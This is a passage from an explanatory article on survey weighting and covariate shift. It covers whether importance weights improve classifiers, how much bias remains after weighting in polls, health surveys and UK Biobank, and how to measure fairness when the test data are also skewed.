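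The precaution can also fail if a proxy for education, such as occupation, keeps a larger feature weight. Low temperatures are therefore risky when the most skewed features are also useful for prediction, as education and employment often are. Hauptmann and Kramer suggest starting at a high temperature and lowering it only until enough people remain for the analysis.

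## Does weighting the training data improve predictions?

In published tests, weighting the training data has rarely improved predictions by much. Weighting trains a model to minimize error in the population, which is the right goal, but it helps only if the model is too simple to fit everyone well, and unequal weights make the model's estimates noisier. The evidence is also limited, because most of the tests used artificial skews and a measure that misses some of the errors weights could fix.

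### When the theory favours weights

The weighted error in a sample estimates the error in the population. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of degree holders and 30% of everyone else. In the polling sample, where 60% of people have a degree, its error rate is 18%. With the weights of 0.5 and 1.75, it is

0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 1.75 × 30% = 24%

The model's weighted error rate is also its error rate in the population, where 30% have a degree. Under covariate shift, training to minimise the weighted error is therefore a search for the model with the lowest error in the population.

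Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting helps and gave sample surveys as one use. If the sample is very large and the model is too simple to represent the true relation, the best weights are the density ratio. If the model can represent the relation, equal weights are best. For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies in between.

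A model that estimates a separate rate for each education group shows why equal weights can be best. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves that the extra error of unweighted training in the population is at most proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S measures how much information the sample gives about the model's parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in those parameters matter in the population. Tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. With one rate per group, this is the sum of each group's population share divided by its sample share, or 0.3/0.6 + 0.7/0.4 = 2.25. A representative sample would give 2, so the skewed sample of 1,000 is about as useful as a representative sample of 889. Weighting can't make up for this loss because the weights cancel out within each group.

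Weighting makes predictions less accurate when the weights vary with features that don't help predict the outcome. The firm that interviewed mostly on the east side of a city, for example, lost much of its precision by weighting and removed no bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that ignoring a relevant shift biases a model, while weighting for an irrelevant one increases its error. Its method first learns a summary of the features that keeps what predicts the outcome, then weights only for shift in that summary.

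A simpler compromise is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. As *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains, a smaller λ moves the weights towards 1, which reduces the variance but corrects less of the skew. In the polling example, where the true employment rate is 66%:

| λ | Weights (degree, no degree) | Weighted share with a degree | Estimated employment | Effective sample size |
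|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 60% | 72% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71, 1.32 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 909 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.75 | 30% | 66% | 727 |

For a model that predicts the same rate for everyone, half-strength weights give a smaller mean squared error than full weights only in samples of fewer than about 90 people. Analysts often choose the weighting strength λ by weighted cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* argues that choosing a single value ignores uncertainty about how much to correct.

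### Large networks can outgrow the weights

Weights influence where a model makes errors if it is too simple to fit all its training data, but a large neural network may fit that data without any errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same answer, similar to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

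Once a network classifies every record correctly, it can reduce its error only by becoming more confident. The error on a record is then roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin by which the network's score favours the right answer. A weight w changes this to

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w)

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. The margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction matters less over time. Eventually, the boundary between the classes depends on where the records lie and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

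Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters, which limits how far the margins can grow, restored some of the weights' influence. Removing records from one class had a lasting effect where weighting did not, which is a reason to subsample when the model is a large network. The weights' influence can also fade slowly. A language model that developers usually train for three or four passes needed more than 100 before its results settled under the most extreme weights.

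These experiments weighted images and text by class rather than to correct a skewed mix of people. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading and also tests covariate shift, where weights made little difference to accuracy. The paper suggests the datasets may have been unsuitable for that test.

Models often can't fit survey data perfectly. If two respondents have identical features but only one has a job, no model can classify both correctly, so the weights still matter. Such matches are less likely in very detailed data. The study of American children by Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 features for about 2,100 families in the half available for training, so a large network could probably fit them all.

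### Two benchmarks from Mainz

The Mainz researchers compared correction methods on public datasets, which let them create a skew and then test the models on unskewed data.

In 2023, Hauptmann and colleagues used five datasets, including the Folktables income and employment tasks. In each of 50 runs, they split the data in half, skewed the training half, and computed weights by comparing it with the test half, without using the test outcomes. The chance of keeping a person in the training half fell with the person's distance from the average, in proportion to

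exp(−0.05 × distance³)

Someone at a distance of 2 was about 67% as likely to stay as an exactly average person, and someone at a distance of 4 was 4% as likely. A pruned decision tree then predicted the outcomes. The table shows the AUROC for the three larger datasets and each method's mean rank across all five.

| Training method | Income | Employment | Job seekers | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
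| Unweighted | 0.809 | 0.857 | 0.730 | 2.3 |
| Propensity weights | 0.807 | 0.850 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.797 | 0.845 | 0.731 | 4.4 |
| Subsampling (MRS) | 0.805 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 1.6 |
| Soft-MRS | 0.803 | 0.855 | 0.732 | 3.0 |

Subsampling had the best mean rank, but it never beat unweighted training by more than 0.003. Each method's results typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so a ranking based on such small differences is weak evidence.

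In 2026, Hauptmann and Kramer used a random forest of 500 trees on eight datasets. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, again giving 50 runs. In each run, they split the training data in half, deleted 90% of the positive cases from one half, and used the other as the reference sample. They left the test data unchanged. The averages in this table are calculated from the published results for the eight datasets.

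| Training method | Income | Employment | Average AUROC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.802 | 1.44 |
| Subsampling (MRS) | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.800 | 1.88 |
| Propensity weights | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 3.88 |
| Feature-weighted MRS, forest | 0.836 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 3.94 |
| Feature-weighted MRS, linear | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.784 | 4.81 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.820 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 5.06 |
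| Trained on unbiased data | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.843 | not ranked |

Unweighted training had the highest AUROC of the six methods on six of the eight datasets. But the choice of method mattered less than the skew. The best and worst methods differed by 0.018 on average, while training on unbiased data beat the best method by 0.041.

Hauptmann and Kramer found no statistically significant difference between plain and feature-weighted subsampling, but their tuning mostly resulted in high temperatures, at which the two methods are nearly the same. At low temperatures, AUROC fell sharply, probably because the forest then made little use of skewed features that were also good predictors. This supports the earlier concern about downweighting education in the downstream model.

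### Why the benchmarks don't settle the question

The 2026 skew was very different from a surplus of graduates. Deleting 90% of positive cases at random multiplies everyone's odds of a positive outcome by 0.1, whatever their features:

| True chance of a positive outcome | Chance in the skewed data |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 47.4% |

The probabilities are badly wrong, but their order is unchanged, so AUROC can stay high. A model that learned these figures and flagged people with a predicted probability above 50% would fail to flag anyone whose true probability was below about 91%.

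Population weights can't correct this skew because it depends on the outcome. Weighting could therefore improve little in the benchmark, and it still added variance. Giving each remaining positive case a weight of ten would have corrected the probabilities, but an analyst would need to know how many cases were missing to choose that weight.

Much of the gap between the skewed and unbiased training data probably comes from the deleted records. In the income task, each half of the training data had about 2,400 people. If 44% earned more than $50,000, as in the team's earlier experiment, the deletion reduced about 1,050 positive cases to 105. Hauptmann and Kramer give another reason unweighted training did best: the deletion skewed the features that best predict the outcome, so methods that removed or downweighted records also lost useful information.

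The 2023 skew was closer to covariate shift, because selection depended on features that the decision tree could use. Weights should in theory help little in that situation, which is consistent with the results. But this skew removed unusual people of every kind, including those with very little schooling and those with a lot, whereas an education skew in a real survey usually runs in one direction. Neither benchmark tested an education skew on a model without an education column, where weights could help more.

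AUROC can also stay the same when decisions improve. In the part-time work example, weighting produced a rule with slightly fewer errors, but AUROC did not change because flagging nobody and flagging everybody both give 0.5. Neither Mainz study reports calibration or errors by group, so a weighted model could have missed fewer people without a degree and still looked no better in the tables.

The real Mainz survey can't fill this gap, because the reference samples don't record whether people voted. Hauptmann and colleagues could only check whether correcting the sample changed the estimated link between resilience and voting. They found no evidence of a link with or without correction. The p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance if none existed, was 0.45 without correction, 0.56 after subsampling and 0.62 with Soft-MRS.

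Tests on US health surveys, which come with official weights, have also had mixed results. Oh and colleagues found that weighted training raised the weighted AUROC from 0.809 to 0.830 in one experiment, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and lowered it slightly in another. In *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026) found only a moderate effect on accuracy.

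### Predicting health from social media

The best evidence in favour of correction comes from a different kind of prediction. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, used posts by 6.06 million Twitter users to predict four health measures for up to 2,041 US counties: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. They weighted each county's users to match its census figures, then averaged the users' language to create the county's features. The weights made these features more accurate, much as they would correct a poll. They did not give some training records more influence than others, because the model learned from the county averages and every county counted equally.

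The team had to estimate users' age, gender, income and education from their language. The estimates were imprecise, especially for income, where their correlation with reported incomes was only 0.41. Standard weights usually made the predictions worse.

Giorgi and colleagues made three changes. The first was to stretch the estimates to match national figures for Twitter users, because the language models had placed too many people near the average. The second was to merge neighbouring income or age groups until each had a minimum number of users. With a minimum of 50, a county with 100 users has at most two groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over the four measures. The last column includes the first two changes, with a minimum of 50 users per group.

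| Users weighted by | Standard weights | Stretched estimates and merged groups |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.640 | |
| Age | 0.487 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Income and education, raked | 0.591 | 0.674 |
| All four, raked | 0.541 | 0.634 |

The third change added a few imaginary users with the same mix as the county's population. Suppose a county has 100 users, and only one belongs to an income group that makes up 10% of residents. That user's weight would be 10. Adding ten imaginary users, one of them in the group, raises the group's share of the sample to 2/110 and lowers the weight to 5.5.

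With all three changes, weighting on income and education raised the average correlation to 0.676. With the best set of weights for each measure, the share of variation between counties that the model explained rose by an average of 17.8%. Most of that average comes from life satisfaction, where the share rose by 53%, from 0.187 to 0.286. For the other three measures, it rose by between 4% and 9%.

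The team chose its settings using the same cross-validated scores it reported, so the gains are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new data. A single lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gains, though, because the model trained with income weights beat the unweighted model at minimum group sizes of 10, 50 and 100.

Income accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The team estimated that 40.5% of Twitter users in the average county had a bachelor's degree, compared with 22.3% of residents. Yet correcting for education alone raised the average correlation only from 0.640 to 0.648, and adding education to the final income weights did not improve it further.

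## What skew is left after weighting?

Weighting corrects a sample on the features used to build the weights, and on other traits only as far as those features predict them. In published tests, it has removed from about a tenth to more than two thirds of the bias. How much it removes depends mainly on which features the survey shares with a good source of population data.

### The conditions for full correction

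Weights can remove all of the skew only if four conditions hold:

- Overlap: every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the sample.
- No selection on unmeasured traits: among people with the same recorded features, taking part doesn't depend on the outcome or on anything linked to it.
- A sound reference sample: the data that supply the population's mix are accurate.
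- Matching measurements: both datasets record each feature in the same way.

Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, a paper on survey weighting, write the condition about unmeasured traits as

Y ⊥ R | X

Y is the outcome, R records whether a person is in the sample, and X is the set of recorded features. The formula means that, among people with the same features, outcomes and participation are independent. This is sufficient when the analyst can weight every combination of features separately. Raking and similar methods match only certain summaries of the features, such as the share with a degree and the share under 40. For these methods, Hartman and colleagues split both the outcome and the chance of taking part into what the summaries explain and what they don't:

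Y = φ(X)β + ε

P(R = 1) = g(φ(X)θ + η)

φ(X) stands for the summaries, β and θ for their effects, and g for a function that keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The weighted average is unbiased if the unexplained parts, ε and η, are independent. An unrecorded trait therefore does no harm unless it is linked to both the outcome and participation. Interest in politics is linked to both in political surveys, and population records rarely include it. No weights can remove the part of its effect that the recorded features don't predict, although an analyst can calculate how wrong a model could be in the worst case.

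Leaving a combination of features out of the weighting can skew results as much as leaving out a single feature. Hartman and colleagues point out that even pollsters who weighted on education in 2016 often failed to correct a shortage of white Midwestern voters with little schooling.

A poor reference sample gives the weights the wrong target. In the original polling example, 80% of degree holders and 60% of other people are in work. If the reference sample has 40% degree holders instead of the true 30%, the weighted estimate is 68% instead of 66%. An accurate reference sample would cause the same error if it counted professional diplomas as degrees, raising the share to 40%, while the survey did not. In both cases the weighted survey matches the reference sample exactly, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability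 and nonprobability samples*, calls uncertainty about the population's makeup an under-appreciated source of error in correcting for nonresponse.

### People the sample doesn't contain

The Mainz survey measured resilience by averaging answers to six questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The Allensbach reference sample includes people who scored between 1 and 2, but the Mainz sample has almost none. Weighting can't correct this lack of overlap because it can't add the missing respondents.

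Hauptmann and colleagues compared the Mainz scores with Allensbach's before and after correction. The table shows the error in the average score and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| | Error in the average score | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 9.0% | 0.337 |
| Subsampling (MRS) | 5.8% | 0.220 |
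| Soft-MRS | 2.5% | 0.173 |

Soft-MRS removed 73% of the error in the average but only 49% of the distance between the distributions. It raised the weights of both the few low scorers and the high scorers, which brought the average close to the correct value but left a gap in the middle of the distribution.

A classifier that predicts voting from resilience would have almost no low scorers to learn from. If 5% of the population scored below 2 but only three of the 579 people in the sample did, each of those three would need a weight of nearly 10. The classifier's predictions for that 5% would depend on whether those three people happened to vote.

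### When employed people are more likely to reply

Suppose the polling firm has a perfect reference sample and no missing groups, but participation depends on employment. As before, 60% of its 1,000 respondents have a degree, compared with 30% of the population. Degree holders reply at the same rate whether or not they work. Among people without a degree, those in work are twice as likely to reply as those out of work, so 75% of respondents without a degree are employed, compared with 60% of all people without a degree.

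| | Population | Raw sample | Weighted on education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| In work, degree | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In work, no degree | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| In work, everyone | 66% | 78% | 76.5% |

Weighting removes only 1.5 of the 12 points of error. The raw error has two parts:

(0.6 − 0.3) × (80 − 75) + 0.7 × (75 − 60) = 1.5 + 10.5

The surplus of graduates causes the 1.5 points, and the surplus of employed people among those without a degree causes the 10.5 points. Education weights can't reduce the 10.5 points because everyone without a degree gets the same weight.

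The usual checks would show no problem. After weighting, a domain classifier that used education would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the effective sample size would be 727. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 80%, well above the true 66%.

A classifier trained on these data would estimate that 25% of people without a degree are out of work, when the true figure is 40%. If an agency used that estimate and offered help to any group in which more than 30% were out of work, it would pass over everyone without a degree, even if the data were weighted on education. In a population of 1,000, that group would include 280 people who are out of work.

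The reference sample doesn't record whether people work, but weighting on a feature related to employment can remove some of the remaining error. Suppose that, among people without a degree, 80% of those in work and 30% of those out of work own a car, and that owning a car has no effect of its own on who replies. If the reference sample records car ownership, weighting on both education and car ownership lowers the estimate from 76.5% to 74.3%. Adding car ownership removes more error than weighting on education did, but the estimate is still more than eight points too high.

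### Pew's test on 24 benchmarks

Researchers can measure the remaining error when they know the true answer from another source. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews in three online opt-in panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, covering subjects such as employment, income, smoking and voting.

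Before weighting, the estimates were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region removed roughly a tenth of this bias, reducing it to about 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity removed another 1.4 points on average. The best result was 6.0 points, so about 70% of the bias remained.

The team tested raking, propensity weights and matching. Matching pairs each person in a reference sample with the most similar respondent and discards unmatched respondents. The table shows the average remaining bias in percentage points.

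| Method | Demographics, 2,000 interviews | Demographics, 8,000 interviews | Political variables added, 2,000 | Political variables added, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weights | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of weighting method, and quadrupling the number of interviews did little to reduce bias. With raking on both sets of features, the larger samples cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the bias at 6.3, so the biased estimates looked more certain.

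Demographic weights had a small effect partly because Pew had asked all three companies to fill the same demographic quotas, which corrected some of the skew before weighting began. The average also hides large differences between questions. Half of the benchmarks had a bias below four points before weighting, while the share who had voted in 2014 was 32 points too high. Even weighting on political variables left that share 17 points too high, though some respondents may have falsely claimed to have voted.

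The results for money and work are the most relevant to an education skew. The samples had too many highly educated people but were also poorer than the population, with fewer people in full-time work:

| | Unweighted samples compared with the population |
|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 6 points too high |
| Less than a high school education | 8 points too low |
| Employed full-time | about 6 points too low |
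| Unemployed, laid off or looking for work | almost 5 points too high |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | about 8 points too low |
| Food stamps in the household in the past year | 13 points too high |

Correcting the education skew increased the average bias on the financial questions. More educated people tend to be better off, so the surplus of graduates had partly offset a shortage of prosperous people. The same could happen in the polling example. If the survey found that only 70% of degree holders and 45% of others were in work, the raw estimate would be 60%, six points below the truth. Weighting on education would lower it to 52.5% and more than double the error. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a feature that measures people's economic situation more directly than education does.

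In *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that the data matter most but argues that better methods can use more of them. He recommends multilevel regression and poststratification, which predicts the outcome for each kind of person and then averages the predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population. The method makes estimates for small groups more stable by using data from similar groups, so analysts can adjust for more features without very noisy results. Mercer replied that this needs a separate model for every question, and a typical Pew survey has about 90. That objection is weaker for an analyst training a classifier, who has only one outcome to model, but the method still needs population data on the relevant features.

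### Two very large vaccination surveys

In 2021, two large US surveys measured COVID-19 vaccination. Delphi-Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 in each round. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared both with official counts of adults who had received a first dose. By mid-May, Delphi-Facebook overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14.

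Household Pulse weighted on education, but Delphi-Facebook did not. The table shows each survey's weighted education mix in late March and the share of each education group in Household Pulse that reported having had a dose.

| | US adults | Household Pulse | Delphi-Facebook | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 39% | 21% | 39% |
| Some college | 30% | 30% | 36% | 44% |
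| Four-year degree | 19% | 17% | 25% | 54% |
| Postgraduate degree | 11% | 13% | 18% | 67% |

As a rough estimate from these figures, education weights would have removed about three points of Delphi-Facebook's error, which was 11 points at the time. The vaccination rates in the last column average about 50% when weighted by the survey's education mix, and between 46% and 47% when weighted by the population's.

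Poor coverage may account for part of the rest. Household Pulse could invite only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number. Neither survey weighted on political party or on whether people lived in cities or rural areas, and both factors are related to vaccination.

Axios-Ipsos, a much smaller survey with about 1,000 responses per round, did better. Its vaccination estimate was 4.2 points too high in mid-May. It recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. In one round, leaving out the 21 respondents from this offline group would have raised the estimate by half a point. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted that round using only age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did in its final adjustment. The error rose to two points, still far below Delphi-Facebook's 11, so most of the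 difference came from who took part, not from the weights. Small surveys aren't always accurate, though. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

Bradley and colleagues explain the errors with a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. ρ is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the data. For Delphi-Facebook in mid-May, N was about 255 million and n about 250,000, so the square root is about 32, and σ was about 0.49. An error of 17 points then requires a correlation of only about 0.01. When the sample is a tiny fraction of the population, a link between vaccination and participation that is far too weak to notice can cause a large error.

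They also calculate how large a simple random sample would need to be to have the same mean squared error. For Delphi-Facebook in April, it was fewer than 10 people. The same calculation for the employment example gives about 15 people before weighting and 20 after. Kish's formula, which ignores bias, gives 727.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccination paper, objects that ρ mixes sampling bias with other survey errors, such as errors from question wording. It adds that no single number can measure a survey's quality for every purpose, and that a survey that gets the level wrong might still track trends. These points are fair in general, but in this case the two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

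### US election polls

Elections provide another check because polls can be compared with the actual vote. In 2016, voters with more education were more likely to support Hillary Clinton, and many state polls had too many graduates and did not correct for it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) identifies this as a cause of the overestimates of Clinton's support. When a university pollster in New Hampshire later weighted the results by education, "everything snapped back to being accurate," the pollster told PolitiFact.

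Education mattered less in 2012 than in 2016. Pew Research Center notes that the least and most educated Americans voted in roughly the same way in 2012, so a surplus of graduates in the sample did little harm. The same skew can therefore cause very different amounts of error from one election to the next.

By 2020, most pollsters had adopted the correction. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that 92% of the 317 state polls that described their adjustments had accounted for education. Yet the national polls were too favourable to Joe Biden by an average of 3.9 percentage points on the margin, and the state polls by 4.3. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) compares three presidential years, covering polls for all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign:

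| | Average size of the error in the margin | Average overstatement of the Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

This suggests that another skew, which education didn't capture, had grown. It doesn't show that education weights made the polls worse. When Clinton and colleagues reweighted 2020 polls to match the actual result, they had to increase the share of Republicans and of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, but the mix of ages, races and education levels barely changed.

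Weighting on party and past vote to reasonable targets didn't fully correct the polls either. The targets may have been wrong, because the 2016 voters who returned in 2020 may have differed from the 2016 electorate as a whole. Or the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't in some way the polls hadn't measured. If the Trump voters who distrusted pollsters were also his most loyal supporters, the Trump voters who answered would have been more likely than the rest to switch to Biden. Clinton and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted.

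For 2024, AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) took the raw data from several dozen polls and applied the same weights to all of them:

| Weights | Average error in the Democrats' favour |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points |
| Demographics | 5.5 points |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | 3.4 points |

Demographic weights removed a little over a third of the error, and adding past vote raised this to about 60%. The comparison is approximate because 11 of the samples had no record of respondents' 2020 votes. Polls with the right number of people from each area could still reach an unrepresentative group within it. In Republican-leaning counties, Republicans were harder to reach than Democrats. Most polls also assumed that the electorate would resemble that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

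### What good reference data can do: UK Biobank

The strongest case for weighting comes from UK Biobank, where the weights that van Alten and colleagues calculated removed, on average, more than two thirds of the bias in the relations they tested. Those weights also brought the mix of volunteers close to the census:

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
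| In paid work | 60.9% | 57.9% | 61.4% |
| Unemployed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Home owner | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |

The volunteers included too few people in paid work and too few unemployed people, because so many were retired. An analyst who recorded only whether people worked would have missed the shortage of unemployed people.

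The weights used these traits, so a trait they didn't use is a better test. The Townsend index measures the deprivation of the area where a person lives, with zero as the UK average and negative values for better-off areas. Weighting moved the volunteers' average from −1.32 to −0.41, about two thirds of the way to zero. It also raised the estimated death rate of physically inactive people from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of the most active people, even though the census has no data on exercise.

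UK Biobank came much closer than the Pew panels to meeting the four conditions. About 95% of people responded to the census, so the reference sample was sound. The team used only questions with the same or similar wording in both sources. It limited the census records to the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited, to improve overlap. The shared features included health, employment, home ownership and number of cars, which are closely related to the outcomes of interest and which Pew's demographic weights did not use.

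After weighting, the study of 491,268 people is only as precise as a representative sample of about 157,000, or 32% of its original size. That is still plenty for most purposes, but the same proportional loss would leave the 579 Mainz participants with the precision of a representative sample of about 185.

Weighting also changes the results of genetic studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with a certain trait. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* used weights based on 14 features and found that they mostly changed the size of genetic effects, not their direction. Some effects grew, such as those for depression and anxiety, and others shrank, such as those for education. In a 2025 follow-up, *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, weighting raised estimates of genetic effects and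 of heritability, the share of variation in a trait that genes explain.

The 2025 study also describes a sign of selection that can be detected without a census. In UK Biobank, sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes that have no known role in determining it. The same false pattern appears in data from the genetic testing company 23andMe, whose customers also chose to take part, but not in studies that enrol people more passively. This is probably because some genetic variants affect willingness to volunteer differently in men and women. Van Alten and colleagues acknowledge that traits the census doesn't measure, such as personality, may also influence who takes part.

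## How can fairness be measured when the test data are skewed too?

Developers usually test a model on records kept out of its training. If those records come from the same survey, they have the same skew, and a model that treats two groups equally in the test may treat them unequally in the population. An auditor with good population data can correct the test results with weights. If those data are incomplete, the auditor can sometimes still calculate an upper limit on the model's error.

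### Weighted error rates by group

Suppose an agency has a new classifier for finding people who are out of work, and tests it on the polling firm's 1,000 respondents. It misses 10% of the out-of-work respondents aged 40 or over and 50% of those under 40, whatever their education. Three quarters of graduates are 40 or over, both in the survey and in the population. Three quarters of respondents without a degree are 40 or over, but in the population only half are, because young people without a degree rarely replied. Within each education group, the share out of work is the same in both age groups.

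| Out-of-work respondents | Number | Missed | Share missed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, 40 or over | 90 | 9 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Degree, under 40 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.5 |
| No degree, 40 or over | 120 | 12 | 10% | 1.17 |
| No degree, under 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 3.5 |

The classifier misses 24 of the 120 graduates and 32 of the 160 people without a degree. Both rates are 20%, so it satisfies equal opportunity in the survey. In the population, half of the people without a degree are under 40, and it misses 30% of those out of work.

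To estimate the population rate from the survey, the auditor adds up weights instead of people:

weighted false negative rate = (total weight of the group's missed cases) / (total weight of all the group's positive cases)

For people without a degree, this is (12 × 1.17 + 20 × 3.5) / (120 × 1.17 + 40 × 3.5), or 84/280, which gives the correct 30%. The false positive rate is calculated the same way, using the weights of people in work.

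Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested the effect of weighting the test data on 116,761 records from a US survey of drug use, which they treated as a complete population. They repeatedly drew samples of 10,000, choosing people over 65 at about four times the rate of those under 50. In each sample, they trained classifiers on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. They also applied each classifier to the whole population to find its true error rates. The weighted estimates were closer to these than the unweighted ones, even for a model whose training data they had balanced by duplicating records with the rarer outcome. Weighted testing is therefore useful even for a model trained without population weights.

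Weights that depend only on the group can't change that group's own error rate. If the auditor had weighted only by education, all 160 people without a degree would have counted 1.75 times, and their error rate would have stayed at 32/160. The overall error rate can still change, as in the original polling example, where education weights raise the classifier's overall rate from 31% to 36%. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that if a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group, the gap in true positive rates is the same in the data as in the population. To find a hidden gap, an auditor has to weight on features that vary within the groups and are related to the model's mistakes.

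An auditor comparing more than two groups needs a way to summarise the differences. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) subtracts the lowest weighted group rate from the highest, and repeats the test on 100 random splits of the data. Its rates measure how often a model's list of possible answers includes the right one, but the same subtraction works for false negative rates. The result needs a margin of error, because small groups' rates differ by chance and comparing only the highest and lowest exaggerates those differences.

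Those margins can be wide. If the agency kept only a fifth of the survey for testing, it would have about eight out-of-work people under 40 without a degree, and they would account for half of their group's total weight. The standard error of the gap between the education groups would be about 12 percentage points, so the agency could easily miss the true gap of 10 points.

Even an accurately measured gap needs interpretation. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, note that a good model will usually have different error rates in groups whose members differ, even when the data are representative. They suggest also comparing the groups after weighting them to the same mix of some other feature. In the agency's case, weighting the groups to the same age mix would remove the gap completely.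 People without a degree are still more likely to miss out on help, but the weighted comparison shows that the classifier's weakness is in finding young people.

### Why a fairness adjustment can leave the harm in place

Developers sometimes set a separate cut-off score for each group to make a model's error rates equal across groups. Kallus and Zhou study what happens when developers choose these cut-offs using skewed data. In their set-up, a past decision, such as a bank's decision to approve a loan, determines who enters the data. The bank learns who repaid only among the people it approved, but it will apply the new model to every applicant. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for any gap in error rates that remains in the full population.

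Suppose a bank approved only applicants with high credit scores in one group but was lenient with the other. In the first group's records, almost everyone who repaid has a high score, so a high cut-off appears to reject very few applicants who would repay. In that group's full population, many people who would repay have lower scores, and the same cut-off rejects them.

Kallus and Zhou express the remaining gap in terms of how much each group's false negative rate changes between the data and the population:

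gap = (rate in data − rate in population for group a) − (rate in data − rate in population for group b)

A positive gap means the model puts group b at a disadvantage. In the agency's survey, the graduates' rate is the same in the data as in the population, while the rate for people without a degree is 20% in the data and 30% in the population. The gap is 0 − (−10), or 10 percentage points.

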